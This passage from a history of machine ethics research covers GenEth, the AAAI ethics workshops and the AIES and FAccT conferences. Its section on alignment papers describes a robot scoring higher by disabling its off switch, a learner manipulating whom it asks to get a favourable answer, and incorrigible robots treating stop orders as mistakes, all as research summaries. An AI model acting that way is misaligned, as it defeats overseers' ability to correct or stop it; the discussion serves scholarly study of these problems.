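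More reinforcement learning researchers took up machine ethics after 2020. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that the number of papers rose steadily to a peak in 2023, though they still appeared in "a wide spectrum of venues". One of them, presented at ICML in 2023, introduced Machiavelli, a benchmark that measures how much an artificial agent trades ethical behaviour for reward.

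### The exceptions

A few machine ethics papers did reach the programmes of large conferences before 2018. The Andersons and Armen presented MedEthEx, their adviser on patients who refuse treatment, at IAAI in 2006. Eight years later, Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, presented a more general program at AAAI's main conference. It is missing from the conference papers in the table above because Tolmeijer and colleagues listed its later journal version. With GenEth added, their list contains eight such papers from 2005 to 2017:

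| Year | Conference | System |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | IAAI | MedEthEx |
| 2008 | AAAI | MoralDM, a model of human moral decisions |
| 2014 | AAAI | GenEth |
| 2016 | AAMAS | Agents that judge their own and each other's behaviour |
| 2017 | AAMAS | A set of logical modules for different ethical theories |
| 2017 | IJCAI | The doctrine of double effect in formal logic |
| 2017 | ICRA | A robot that mediates between patients and carers |
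| 2017 | IROS | HERA, a software library for moral reasoning in robots |

Five of the eight papers appeared in 2016 and 2017. The other three appeared between 2005 and 2015, all at AAAI or its applications conference.

Several of these systems combine two ethical theories. MoralDM first checks whether a choice involves a "sacred value", something such as a human life that people refuse to trade for other benefits. If so, the program follows rules; otherwise it picks the option with the best consequences. The IJCAI paper on double effect also combines rules with consequences. Under that doctrine, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine that could shorten the patient's life if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain and the benefit is great enough. A program that applies the doctrine must therefore represent what an agent intends as well as what happens.

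None of the eight systems used a neural network. MedEthEx and GenEth learned from examples, and the Andersons listed both "machine learning" and "machine ethics" among GenEth's keywords (Anderson and Anderson). But both systems used inductive logic programming, which produces readable rules. The Andersons preferred it to support vector machines, a popular statistical method, because a machine should be able to explain its choices and ethicists can supply only a few examples.

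### How GenEth learns a principle

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties for one dilemma, whereas GenEth starts with none and builds the list during a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time, saying which action is better and which features matter in each. GenEth turns each feature into a duty to increase or reduce it.

The Andersons' main example is a car that can take over from its driver. The numbers in this table are the better action's scores minus the other action's scores:

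| Situation | Better action | Avoiding collisions | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver keeps drifting out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger | Leave the driver alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
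| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay, with another vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. The driver is going far too fast for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Like MedEthEx, GenEth starts from a rule that accepts every action and makes it stricter until it fits the cases so far:

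1. After case 1, an action is preferable if it scores no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.
2. Case 2 contradicts this, since taking control is better there although it scores 2 points worse on autonomy. GenEth now accepts an action if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 point worse on both staying in lane and autonomy.
3. Case 3 introduces speed and harm, but the rule already gives the right answer and stays the same.
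4. In case 4 the ethicist needs stronger scores for collisions and harm, so GenEth widens those scales from ±1 to ±2 and adds a third way for an action to qualify.

The widening of the scale is an example of how GenEth can help ethicists. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, name a feature that only one case has, or say that a feature is stronger in one of them. A philosopher might ask the same of a student who judges two apparently identical cases differently.

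After all six cases, GenEth prefers an action if at least one of these statements is true:

- It is at least 1 point better on staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better on avoiding collisions.
- It is at least 1 point better on preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 point better on the speed limit and no more than 1 point worse on preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 point worse on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

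This rule has a serious gap. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control is preferable under the first statement because it returns the car to its lane, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third because it better prevents harm. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. If an ethicist entered this case, GenEth would add a condition about harm to the first statement. The Andersons acknowledged that so few cases could not cover everything a driver might do. They expected more cases to refine the rule, but someone has to think of those cases, preferably before a car encounters them.

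### The test with five ethicists

The Andersons tested GenEth with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminders to take medicine, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. Individual agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and on each question most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth.

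The result is less impressive than it sounds. The ethicist who agreed every time was the project's own, and the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Seventeen of the 28 questions came from GenEth's training cases, so the program was bound to reproduce their verdicts. On those questions, the test can show whether other ethicists accept the verdicts GenEth was given, but it can't show whether GenEth learned to judge new cases. Only two of the eight driving questions were new, and neither would have revealed the problem with the child in the road.

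The ethicists disagreed with the program most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had addressed eight years earlier. The Andersons doubted that anyone would leave such a sensitive decision to a machine.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected that tests of this kind examine a machine's decisions and ignore its reasoning. They preferred to verify how the machine reaches a decision. GenEth's rule at least makes this possible, since anyone can read it and look for gaps.

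### Five demonstrations

In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of five demonstrations of ethical robots, including GenEth, which is an analysis program rather than a robot.

Winfield's own group built another. In its experiments, one robot stands in for a person walking towards a hole. A second robot simulates the results of its possible actions and moves to intervene if it predicts that the "person" will fall in. Bringsjord's team had a robot guard a prisoner of war and decide whether to hit back when attacked. Gordon Briggs and Scheutz built the robot that refuses an instruction if obeying would harm it. The fifth, from Arkin's group, is the mediator presented at ICRA in 2017. It listens to a patient and a carer, and speaks up if the patient shouts, goes quiet or gets up to leave, or if a medicine may be unsafe.

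Critics said that such robots were merely safer than usual. If they were right, even a count of five explicit ethical agents is too high. Winfield and colleagues replied that a passer-by who stops a child from walking into a hole acts both safely and morally, because of the intention behind the act. They accepted that robots have no intentions, but said that the robots' designers do. That defence makes the robots sound like Moor's implicit ethical agents, whose good behaviour comes from their designers, and Winfield and colleagues themselves called the five only "arguably" explicit agents. A moral philosopher they quoted thought the group could claim that its robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action, but not that it can choose the right action all things considered.

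The survey has 48 machines rather than five demonstrations mainly because the two teams counted different things. Tolmeijer and colleagues included designs that someone else could build, and only about a quarter of their papers used a real or simulated robot. Their list also leaves out two of the five demonstrations, the prison guard and the robot that refuses instructions.

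## The AAAI workshops and symposium on AI and ethics, 2015–2017

For nearly ten years after the Arlington symposium, AAAI held few meetings on ethics. *Reports of the AAAI 2014 Conference Workshops* (2015) covers fifteen workshops at that year's main conference, on subjects from computer poker to film editing, and none was about ethics. Researchers could still raise the subject at meetings on other topics, as Cindy Mason of Stanford did in 2008 in a paper for an AAAI workshop on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). She argued that human-level AI would need compassion.

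### The reminder robot of 2008

In November 2008 AAAI held another symposium on eldercare in Arlington, with a panel on machine ethics. The audience saw the video of the robot that lectures a woman about her pills while a relative watches online. Moral Machines reported two further faults in the robot's behaviour.

The robot promises to tell the woman when her favourite show and "the game" are on. Keeping a promise can conflict with a more important duty, for example if the show starts while she is on the phone to a doctor, and the robot did not seem able to decide which should take priority. When the show does start, she has guests and tells the robot to go away. It replies "You don't love me anymore", which makes the guests laugh. The objection on the blog was that this leads a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship that the robot cannot provide.

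According to the blog, if such a simple machine has so many ethical faults, concern about the behaviour of autonomous systems is overdue. The video shows that designers need to think about ethics, but they could correct most of these faults by deleting the joke and asking the woman whether her relative may watch. Only the conflict over promises requires a machine that can weigh one duty against another.

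### Austin, January 2015

The workshop "AI and Ethics" took place on 25 January 2015 at AAAI's main conference in Austin, Texas. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher based in Australia, edited the proceedings. The computer science index dblp lists fourteen papers from the workshop on its *AAAI Workshop* page. Judging by their titles, six were on machine ethics and five on alignment. The other three included one on the future of work and one on teaching AI ethics with science fiction.

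The Andersons contributed a paper, and Winfield contributed one with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher of Liverpool. Ganascia and eighteen others wrote a paper on ethical conflicts between artificial agents. Three people from MIRI wrote on alignment, as did Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark. Hibbard, whose paper the Arlington organisers had turned down, contributed a new one about learning agents that corrupt the source of their own rewards.

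*1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (University of Liverpool, 2015), a blog post by the Liverpool team's speaker, describes the discussions at the conference. Nearly all the talks on dilemmas used a version of the trolley problem in which a computer advises the person at the lever. Speakers asked whether the computer could lie about how many people were on the track, or persuade the person to act by promising that they would be a hero. They also asked what makes people trust a computer so much that they stop using their own judgement.

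Participants disagreed about where to put ethics in a machine. The Liverpool team put it in a separate layer, which removes unacceptable options before the robot chooses. In Winfield's earlier experiment with the hole, this meant removing every option that kept the robot out of the way, so the robot had to bump into the "person". The team used model checking, a method that examines every state a program can reach, to prove that the layer filters options as the programmer intended. The proof does not show that the programmer's priorities are right, or that the robot has correctly predicted where the person will walk.

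Many others at the workshop preferred a single utility function, which gives each option one score covering ethics and everything else, and the robot picks the option with the highest score. Suppose a delivery robot is late and could save time by driving over somebody's foot. A filter can forbid this however late the robot is, while a utility function rules it out only if the penalty for hurting someone always exceeds the value of the time saved. But when every option does some harm, a strict filter might remove them all, while a utility function can still rank them.

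Armstrong's paper dealt with a problem for machines that learn their values from people. In his "cake or death" example, a robot thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is good or that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or kill three people. If it counts one point for each good deed, killing has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Asking somebody first and then doing the right thing is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so an honest learner would ask. But a robot that can choose whom to ask can expect 3 points by finding someone who will say "death". Armstrong wanted to design learners that gain nothing by influencing the answer.

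### Phoenix, February 2016

Walsh chaired the second workshop, "AI, Ethics, and Society", in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016), in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, list seven talks and six posters in the morning. The proceedings contain eleven of these thirteen papers, omitting Walsh's and Bryson's. Bryson spoke on "Patiency Is Not a Virtue", her argument from Birmingham against building machines that deserve moral concern. The official report misprinted the title as "Patience Is Not a Virtue".

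Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed teaching values to machines through stories. A robot sent to fetch medicine might steal it because that is the fastest way to get it. If the robot has learned from many stories about pharmacy visits that customers wait in line and pay, its designers can reward it for doing the same. Rzepka and Araki had suggested a similar approach at Arlington, learning normal behaviour from the web. Stories are useful for this because they often show how people should behave, but many also show theft succeeding.

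Walsh gave the most controversial talk, on why the "technological singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, may never happen. Conn (2016) reports in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* that Walsh pointed out that people know far more than they used to but find it just as hard to learn a language. He saw no reason to think machines would be better at learning to learn. Even if they did improve, each gain might be smaller than the last, so a machine that started at 100 and gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on would never pass 120.

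Members of the audience disagreed aloud with Walsh. The arithmetic shows that self-improvement can have a limit, but not where that limit would be. For example, a machine whose first gain was 1,000 points would approach 2,100. Walsh expected superintelligent systems of some kind, and worried about weapons and jobs. Tegmark got a laugh by observing that both sides could be right, since Walsh was arguing that a singularity might not happen and the audience that it might.

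The afternoon was for people with grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found. Elon Musk had funded the grants with a $10 million donation. About a dozen recipients gave short talks. Several were established AI researchers, such as Manuela Veloso, who spoke about getting AI systems to explain themselves. Fuxin Li showed how changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a program misidentify it. This is a problem of reliability and security that would exist even if everyone agreed about ethics.

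The day ended with a panel on research directions, but sources disagree about who was on it. Albrecht and colleagues list Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, Vincent Conitzer, David Parkes, Percy Liang, Stefano Ermon and Benjamin Rubinstein. The same six names appear in the tentative schedule that the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) gave before the event. Conn, who wrote four days after the event and published a photograph of the panel, lists Conitzer, Ermon and Rubinstein with Francesca Rossi, Nate Soares, Roman Yampolskiy and AAAI president Tom Dietterich. Conn is probably right, and the official list from Albrecht and colleagues probably came from the schedule.

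The panellists discussed how to keep people from misusing or hacking a good AI. A program that helps voters choose a candidate, for instance, could secretly favour one. Judy Goldsmith asked from the audience whether an AI should be able to feel pain, a question Bryson had answered that morning, and a long discussion followed.

### Stanford, March 2016

Five weeks later, AAAI held a symposium at Stanford called "Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents". It was one of seven in the spring series, according to *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series* (Amato, Amir and colleagues, 2017), whose co-authors included Bryson, Indurkhya and Stojanov. Indurkhya and Stojanov also chaired the Kraków conference in November, and the two programmes have much in common. AAAI's *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016) lists fourteen papers, including one by Asaro on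 liability and one by Bendel on decision trees for simple moral machines.

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson made the same case as in Phoenix, concluding that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". Benjamin Kuipers, who had opened the Phoenix workshop, spoke about morality for robots.

Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and, on two of the papers, Luis Martinez-Vaquero wrote about how cooperation, apology, forgiveness and guilt might evolve in populations of artificial agents. In this kind of research, simulated agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and strategies that do well spread. An apology can save a partnership after a mistake, but only if the agent apologising gives something up, because otherwise cheats will apologise every time and carry on cheating. This method can explain why a moral habit might help a group without anyone choosing a moral theory,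 although a habit that spreads is not always a good one, since members of gangs also cooperate.

None of the alignment authors from Austin or Phoenix had a paper at Stanford.

### San Francisco, February 2017

Walsh also chaired the third workshop, on 4 February 2017, with a committee that included Boddington, Bryson, Goldsmith, Kuipers and Miles Brundage. AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* lists ten papers, an invited talk by Milind Tambe on AI for social good, and a panel on value alignment.

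The Andersons and Vincent Berenz presented a robot whose behaviour follows a principle learned from cases. Rossi and two colleagues looked for compact ways to represent ethical theories. Briggs, who had helped to build a robot that refuses harmful instructions, and three co-authors presented a framework for "AI rebellion". Shortly afterwards came a talk on how to ensure that a robot lets people switch it off. The two aims conflict only partly, since a robot can refuse to knock over a patient and still let people switch it off.

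This table sorts the papers at all four meetings by their titles:

| Meeting | Papers | Machine ethics | Alignment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, January 2015 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Phoenix, February 2016 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Stanford, March 2016 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| San Francisco, February 2017 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 51 | 22 | 13 | 16 |

Some papers fit more than one column. Riedl and Harrison's paper on stories, for example, counts here as alignment because its title refers to human values.

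### Three papers on keeping control

Each workshop included a paper that became well known in alignment research. All three are about limiting the damage if people give a machine the wrong goal.

"Corrigibility", by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong, appeared at the Austin workshop. A corrigible machine cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing its task and 1 point for shutting down when someone presses a button. It will score higher if it disables the button. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 20, it will score higher by pressing the button itself. If they set the reward to exactly 10, the robot has no preference, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to put one in any machine it builds. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, and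 left the problem open.

Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented "Quantilizers" in Phoenix. In the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor imagines a machine that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a range of actions that are fairly safe on average, such as the trades people normally make. It ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the top part, say the best 10%. If one normal trade in 10,000 would cause a crash, at most one in 1,000 of the top 10% would. In general, choosing from the top fraction *q* multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/*q*.

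The limit holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous. But the machine may give up a good deal of profit, and the risk adds up over time. If each trade has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, a machine that makes 1,000 independent trades has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. Somebody must also supply an initial safe range of actions, which is difficult for a task that people have never done.

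The third paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, suggests that a robot will accept an off switch if it is unsure what people want. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as the other two options, because the person will stop the action only when it would do harm.

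Suppose an action is worth 10 points if it helps and −10 if it harms, while switching off is worth 0. The table gives the robot's expected score:

| Robot's choice | Robot is 60% sure the action helps | Robot is 95% sure the action helps |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong 20% of the time | 4 | 7.5 |

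The less certain robot waits in both cases, but the more certain one acts without waiting if the person is prone to mistakes. Designers therefore need to keep the robot uncertain, but it becomes more certain as it learns what people want. If it started with a mistaken idea of what people might want, it could become confident in a wrong conclusion about their wishes.

The Andersons designed MedEthEx to find the right principle for a particular dilemma. The three alignment papers don't specify which actions are right, and their methods would work for people with very different moral views, so they don't prevent misuse, for example by a burglar. Machine ethics has the opposite weakness, because even a good principle can go wrong in a case its designers did not foresee, and someone then has to be able to stop the machine.

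"The Off-Switch Game" also appeared in the main track of IJCAI in 2017, so work from these workshops did reach a leading conference.

### Whether the two groups used each other's work

The clearest exchange, in San Francisco, was about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. Russell and others had suggested that machines could learn people's values this way. In "Value Alignment or Misalignment", Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz replied that behaviour alone is a poor guide to norms, which often depend on what happened earlier or what would have happened otherwise. For example, a robot that sees someone hand over money cannot tell from that action whether the person is repaying a debt or giving a present. The three wanted machines to combine learning with explicit norms, so that people could hold the machines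 to account. Russell and Scheutz then sat on the same panel, with Conitzer and Walsh.

David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman had already combined the two subjects in Phoenix. They treated ethical decisions as a reinforcement learning problem and used Armstrong's "cake or death" as one of their test cases.

The Future of Life Institute also funded projects close to machine ethics. Conitzer's grant talk in Phoenix was called "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence". A year later he presented a paper on moral decisions with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others. Rossi's grant funded work on safety constraints and ethical principles in group decisions.

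These examples show that some people read work from both original groups, but most of these readers were AI researchers who belonged to neither. The Andersons and MIRI's authors were both on the Austin programme and shared a technical subject, the single utility function. Even so, researchers writing about patients who miss their medication and those writing about a machine that disables its off switch had little reason to cite each other.

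### Why AAAI took up the subject

Albrecht and colleagues called the 2016 workshop a response to an "increasing appetite" for discussions of AI and ethics inside and outside AI research. AAAI's 2015 conference had already responded to public concern. In *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Morris, Koenig and colleagues (2015) grouped the Austin workshop with a tutorial on technological unemployment and a debate on autonomous weapons as events on AI and society. They thought the discussions about the future of AI timely because of recent press coverage.

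In that debate, Arkin faced Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, and Dietterich moderated. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Goose (2015) thanked AAAI for highlighting the issue that year and called fully autonomous weapons a new method of war. Opponents of these weapons were campaigning for a ban, which gave AI researchers a practical reason to take a position.

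Musk announced his donation to the Future of Life Institute only ten days before the first workshop, so the new money cannot explain that event, but it does explain much of the second, in Phoenix. Recipients of the institute's grants filled the afternoon there, and Richard Mallah of the institute arranged that part of the programme. The number of alignment talks in Phoenix is therefore better evidence of what the institute had funded than of what AAAI's members wanted to discuss.

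Senior researchers made the subject more respectable by taking part. The seven editors of the 2016 proceedings included Russell, Kuipers, Moshe Vardi, Sven Koenig and Blai Bonet, the last two of whom had chaired the programme of the main AAAI conference in 2015. The organisers of the 2005 symposium at Arlington, by contrast, were specialists in machine ethics. In their 2017 announcement, Walsh's committee traced the workshops back to the one in Austin and did not mention the Arlington symposium.

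## The move to conferences on AI, ethics and society

On 20 September 2017, seven months after the San Francisco workshop, ACM SIGAI, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), announced the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), a full conference on the same subjects. AAAI and the ACM would run it together, starting in New Orleans in February 2018.

### How AIES began

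The call for papers for the *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES) listed twelve topics. "Building ethical AI systems" came first and "Moral machine decision making" third, so the organisers wanted papers on machine ethics. The other topics included value alignment, fairness, jobs and law.

Authors could ask the organisers to print only a one-page abstract, with a link to the full paper, so that they could still submit the paper to a journal later. This helped with the old problem of publishing across two disciplines, because a philosopher could speak at a computer science conference without giving up a journal article.

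AIES had four programme chairs, each for a different subject. Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, was the chair for jobs, Gary Marchant for law, Huw Price for philosophy and Francesca Rossi for AI. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors, including IBM, DeepMind's ethics group and the Future of Life Institute.

The chairs accepted 61 of 162 submissions, or 38%. The 2025 chairs accepted 238 of 748, or 32%, according to AIES's *The Program Guide* (2025). The rate was also 32% in 2019 and 29% in 2023, although the 2025 chairs called their selection the most competitive so far. AIES is therefore harder to get into than most symposia, but easier than the leading AI conferences.

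More than 300 people attended the conference in New Orleans, and registration sold out. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei reported on it in the ACM group's newsletter, AI Matters (*Annotated Table of Contents*, 2018). They found the papers "all over the place", often with little connection to each other. The conference reminded Kuipers of a major AI conference in 1973, when AI itself was young.

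The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence, the subject of Hibbard's rejected paper in 2005. Wallach was among the speakers.

### The Moral Machine

Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT gave the first invited talk, on the Moral Machine. This is an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the player chooses which of two groups of people it will kill. The groups differ in number, age, sex and other respects. Three million people had made 40 million decisions, and the answers varied between clusters of countries.

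Kuipers and Mattei report that the experimenters meant to describe people's attitudes, not to find the right answers, but that readers kept taking the results as advice. This was understandable, since according to the abstract in the programme guide, the talk would discuss how these preferences could help progress towards "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". Rzepka and Araki's plan to learn ethics from the web had the same weakness, since popular views can be wrong. Critics at AIES also doubted whether answers about such unrealistic cases meant much.

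### Machine ethics on the first programme

AIES had a session called "Machine Ethics", but only one of its four talks was about how to make a machine behave ethically. The other three were about the rights of service robots, the moral status of intelligent machines and people's trust in healthcare AI.

In that talk, John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim presented an alternative to the Andersons' method of learning principles from ethicists' intuitions. They held that an action comes with a reason and so has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which also suits a computer. They wanted to derive ethical principles from what makes such reasons coherent, much as Powers had tried to do with Kant. This avoids the problem of conflicting intuitions among ethicists, but as with Kant's test, the result depends heavily on how people describe an action's reason.

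Several other papers, in different sessions, continued older discussions. One of them, by Sjur Dyrkolbotn, Truls Pedersen and Marija Slavkovik in a session on legal responsibility, returned to Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. The law may have to apply different rules to machines that reason about ethics and machines that merely behave safely, so the boundary between them needs to be clear.

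Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield contributed "The Dark Side of Ethical Robots". In three experiments, they showed how easily someone could change a robot like Winfield's, which steps in to protect a person, so that it competed with the person or behaved aggressively. A robot that can predict harm well enough to prevent it can also use those predictions to cause it. Anyone who can alter the robot's goals can therefore misuse its ethical abilities, so good design cannot replace security or law.

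Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" questioned the result in "The Off-Switch Game" that a robot unsure of what people want will let them switch it off. Carey pointed out that this depends on the programmers having described the problem correctly. If they wrongly rule out the possibility that a person dislikes noise, a robot that vacuums at night could learn everything else about the person, become confident that vacuuming is good, and treat the order to stop as a mistake.

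### How the share of machine ethics changed

This table classifies the papers at the first AIES conference and the 2025 one by their titles. The 2018 figures come from AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018), and the 2025 figures are approximate.

| Subject | 2018 papers | 2018 share | 2025 papers | 2025 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building ethical machines | 14 | 23% | about 8 | 3% |
| Alignment | 3 | 5% | about 12 | 5% |
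| Fairness and bias | 11 | 18% | about 50 | 21% |
| Governance and law | 10 | 16% | about 42 | 18% |
| Other | 23 | 38% | about 126 | 53% |
| Total | 61 | 100% | 238 | 100% |

Many titles fit two rows. For example, Rachel Freedman and colleagues adapted a program that matches kidney donors with patients so that it reflects people's moral views. Their paper counts as alignment because its title contains "align", but the Andersons would have recognised the problem as machine ethics. Some of the eight papers counted as machine ethics in 2025 are also doubtful fits, such as a study of how chatbots break the ethical standards of mental health counselling.

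Different choices would not change the main result. Machine ethics would have needed about 55 papers in 2025 to keep its share of 23%, and the programme did not have that many, however they were classified. The number of such papers fell while the conference almost quadrupled in size. The share had been 43% at the four AAAI meetings of 2015 to 2017, so it was already falling when AIES began.

Alignment's share stayed at about 5%, so it did not take the place of machine ethics. Most of the growth was in the "Other" row, which in 2018 included explanation methods, privacy and a model for classifying gang crimes. By 2025 it included studies of chatbot companions, AI in hospitals, data workers and how people use language models.

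The researchers who founded machine ethics wanted programs that could apply a principle to a new dilemma, and a fairness adjustment does not do that. One could still argue that the fairness papers are machine ethics. A loan program that its designers have adjusted to treat two groups equally is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because its good behaviour is part of the design. If the fairness papers are counted, the combined share falls from 41% to 24%, which is a smaller drop than without them but still a large one.

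The 2026 conference, held in Malmö in October, had a similar emphasis. Its call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2026), describes AI systems as "infrastructural components" that shape government, work and social relations. The 2018 call began with AI's growing presence in daily life and invited work on building ethical systems, among other topics. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists keynotes on human rights, Nordic public services, computer security and the limits of responsible AI.

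The disciplines have changed less than the topics. According to AAAI (2026), each year's programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. Philosophers still take part, but they now discuss a much wider range of questions.

### FAccT and its workshops

Research on fairness also got its own conference. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at NIPS in December 2014. After several more workshops, a separate conference called FAT* met in New York in February 2018, three weeks after the first AIES. It joined the ACM the following year and is now called FAccT.

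In a typical problem, a bank's program approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. Researchers ask whether anything justifies the difference, who is responsible for it, and how a rejected applicant can find out why. They study and correct the program but don't expect it to weigh duties itself.

FAccT received a record 812 papers in 2025 and accepted 218, or 26.8% (FAccT, 2025). Almost 700 reviewers and 117 area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, took part. The organisers had broadened the list of topics and recruited reviewers from different fields.

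Fairness researchers had an advantage over machine ethicists because they started at a machine learning conference. They could also state many of their questions in statistical terms, such as whether two groups have the same error rate. Machine learning researchers could work on such questions without first choosing a moral theory. Machine ethicists had started among philosophers and logicians, and they had to explain at greater length why their problem mattered for a learning system.

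### Who moved to AIES

Most of the founders of machine ethics did not move to the conferences on AI, ethics and society. The list of accepted papers for 2018 includes nothing by the Andersons, Armen, Bringsjord, McLaren, Guarini, Moor, Powers, Grau or Torrance. Of the better-known Arlington contributors, only Wallach had a paper. He wrote it with Marchant, and it proposed a way to govern AI and robots, which was a change of subject from machine ethics.

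The word "move" describes the people from the later AAAI workshops much better. Walsh, Boddington, Goldsmith and Kuipers, who had helped to organise those workshops, were all on the programme committee of the first AIES. Boddington spoke on the opening panel, and the other three had papers there. Conitzer, Rossi and Riedl, who had presented at the workshops, also had papers, as did Scheutz, whose two posters with Daniel Kasenberg were about learning norms and dealing with conflicts between them.

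Most of these people were established AI researchers who could publish elsewhere. They helped turn a workshop into a conference, which then attracted lawyers, economists and fairness researchers who had never been part of machine ethics.

Some of the regulars came back in 2025 with different subjects:

- Riedl, who had proposed teaching values to machines through stories, wrote with Deven Desai on AI agents and the law.
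- Rossi, who had looked for compact ways to represent ethical theories, wrote with four others about companies' investments in AI ethics and governance.
- Bryson wrote with Chris Schmitz about the moral agency needed when public offices use AI.
- Briggs was still working on robots that refuse instructions. He and four co-authors studied whether a robot that rejects an order should explain that the act is wrong or that it cannot do it.

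Briggs is the exception in this small group. People who stay in a field for ten years often change topics. Also, by 2025 companies and governments were using AI systems widely, which raised practical questions about law and responsibility. These four careers cannot show whether AIES drew people away from machine ethics or suited what they already wanted to do.

### What continued in the older venues

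The Andersons continued to publish on machine ethics after 2017, but in a journal. Their article with Vincent Berenz on a robot for eldercare appeared in the March 2019 issue of *Proceedings of the IEEE*, which Winfield edited with Katina Michael, Jeremy Pitt and Vanessa Evers. In the same issue, Winfield, Dennis, Fisher and Paul Bremner wrote about ethical robots whose reasoning people can inspect and verify. The issue was about machine ethics, but its subtitle, "The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems", also included governance.

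In the same issue, Stephen Cave and three colleagues asked whether people should pursue machine ethics. They thought it might improve the behaviour of machines and people, but they saw four risks. An ethical machine might fail, or somebody might corrupt it. It might spread one set of values at the expense of others. Its makers might create a being that deserves moral concern, which was Bryson's worry in Birmingham. People who leave moral decisions to machines might also get worse at making them. People get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable, so this last risk is more specific to machine ethics than the first, which applies to any safety system.

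Cave had also shared the best paper award at the first AIES, for a paper on the dangers of describing AI as a race between countries. Researchers like him used both kinds of venue, depending on which suited the work.

In 2021 Springer published the first issue of *AI and Ethics*, edited by John MacIntyre and Larry Medsker. Medsker had been the public policy officer of ACM SIGAI, which helped to start AIES. Machine ethicists now had a permanent journal and no longer had to wait for a guest editor to organise a special issue. But the journal covers all of AI ethics, so their articles appear among many on bias, regulation and education.

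The small meetings also continued. AAAI held a spring symposium on ethics, safety and trustworthiness in intelligent agents at Stanford in 2018, weeks after the first AIES. Robophilosophy's *AI and Society* describes the spring symposia of 2016, 2017 and 2018 as highlights for machine ethics. From 2019 the organisers of each symposium had to publish the papers themselves, so authors were no longer guaranteed an AAAI technical report. Dennis, who had a poster on moral dilemmas at the first AIES, co-edited the proceedings of the AISB symposium on moral agency that spring. AISB and IACAP also continue to invite contributions.

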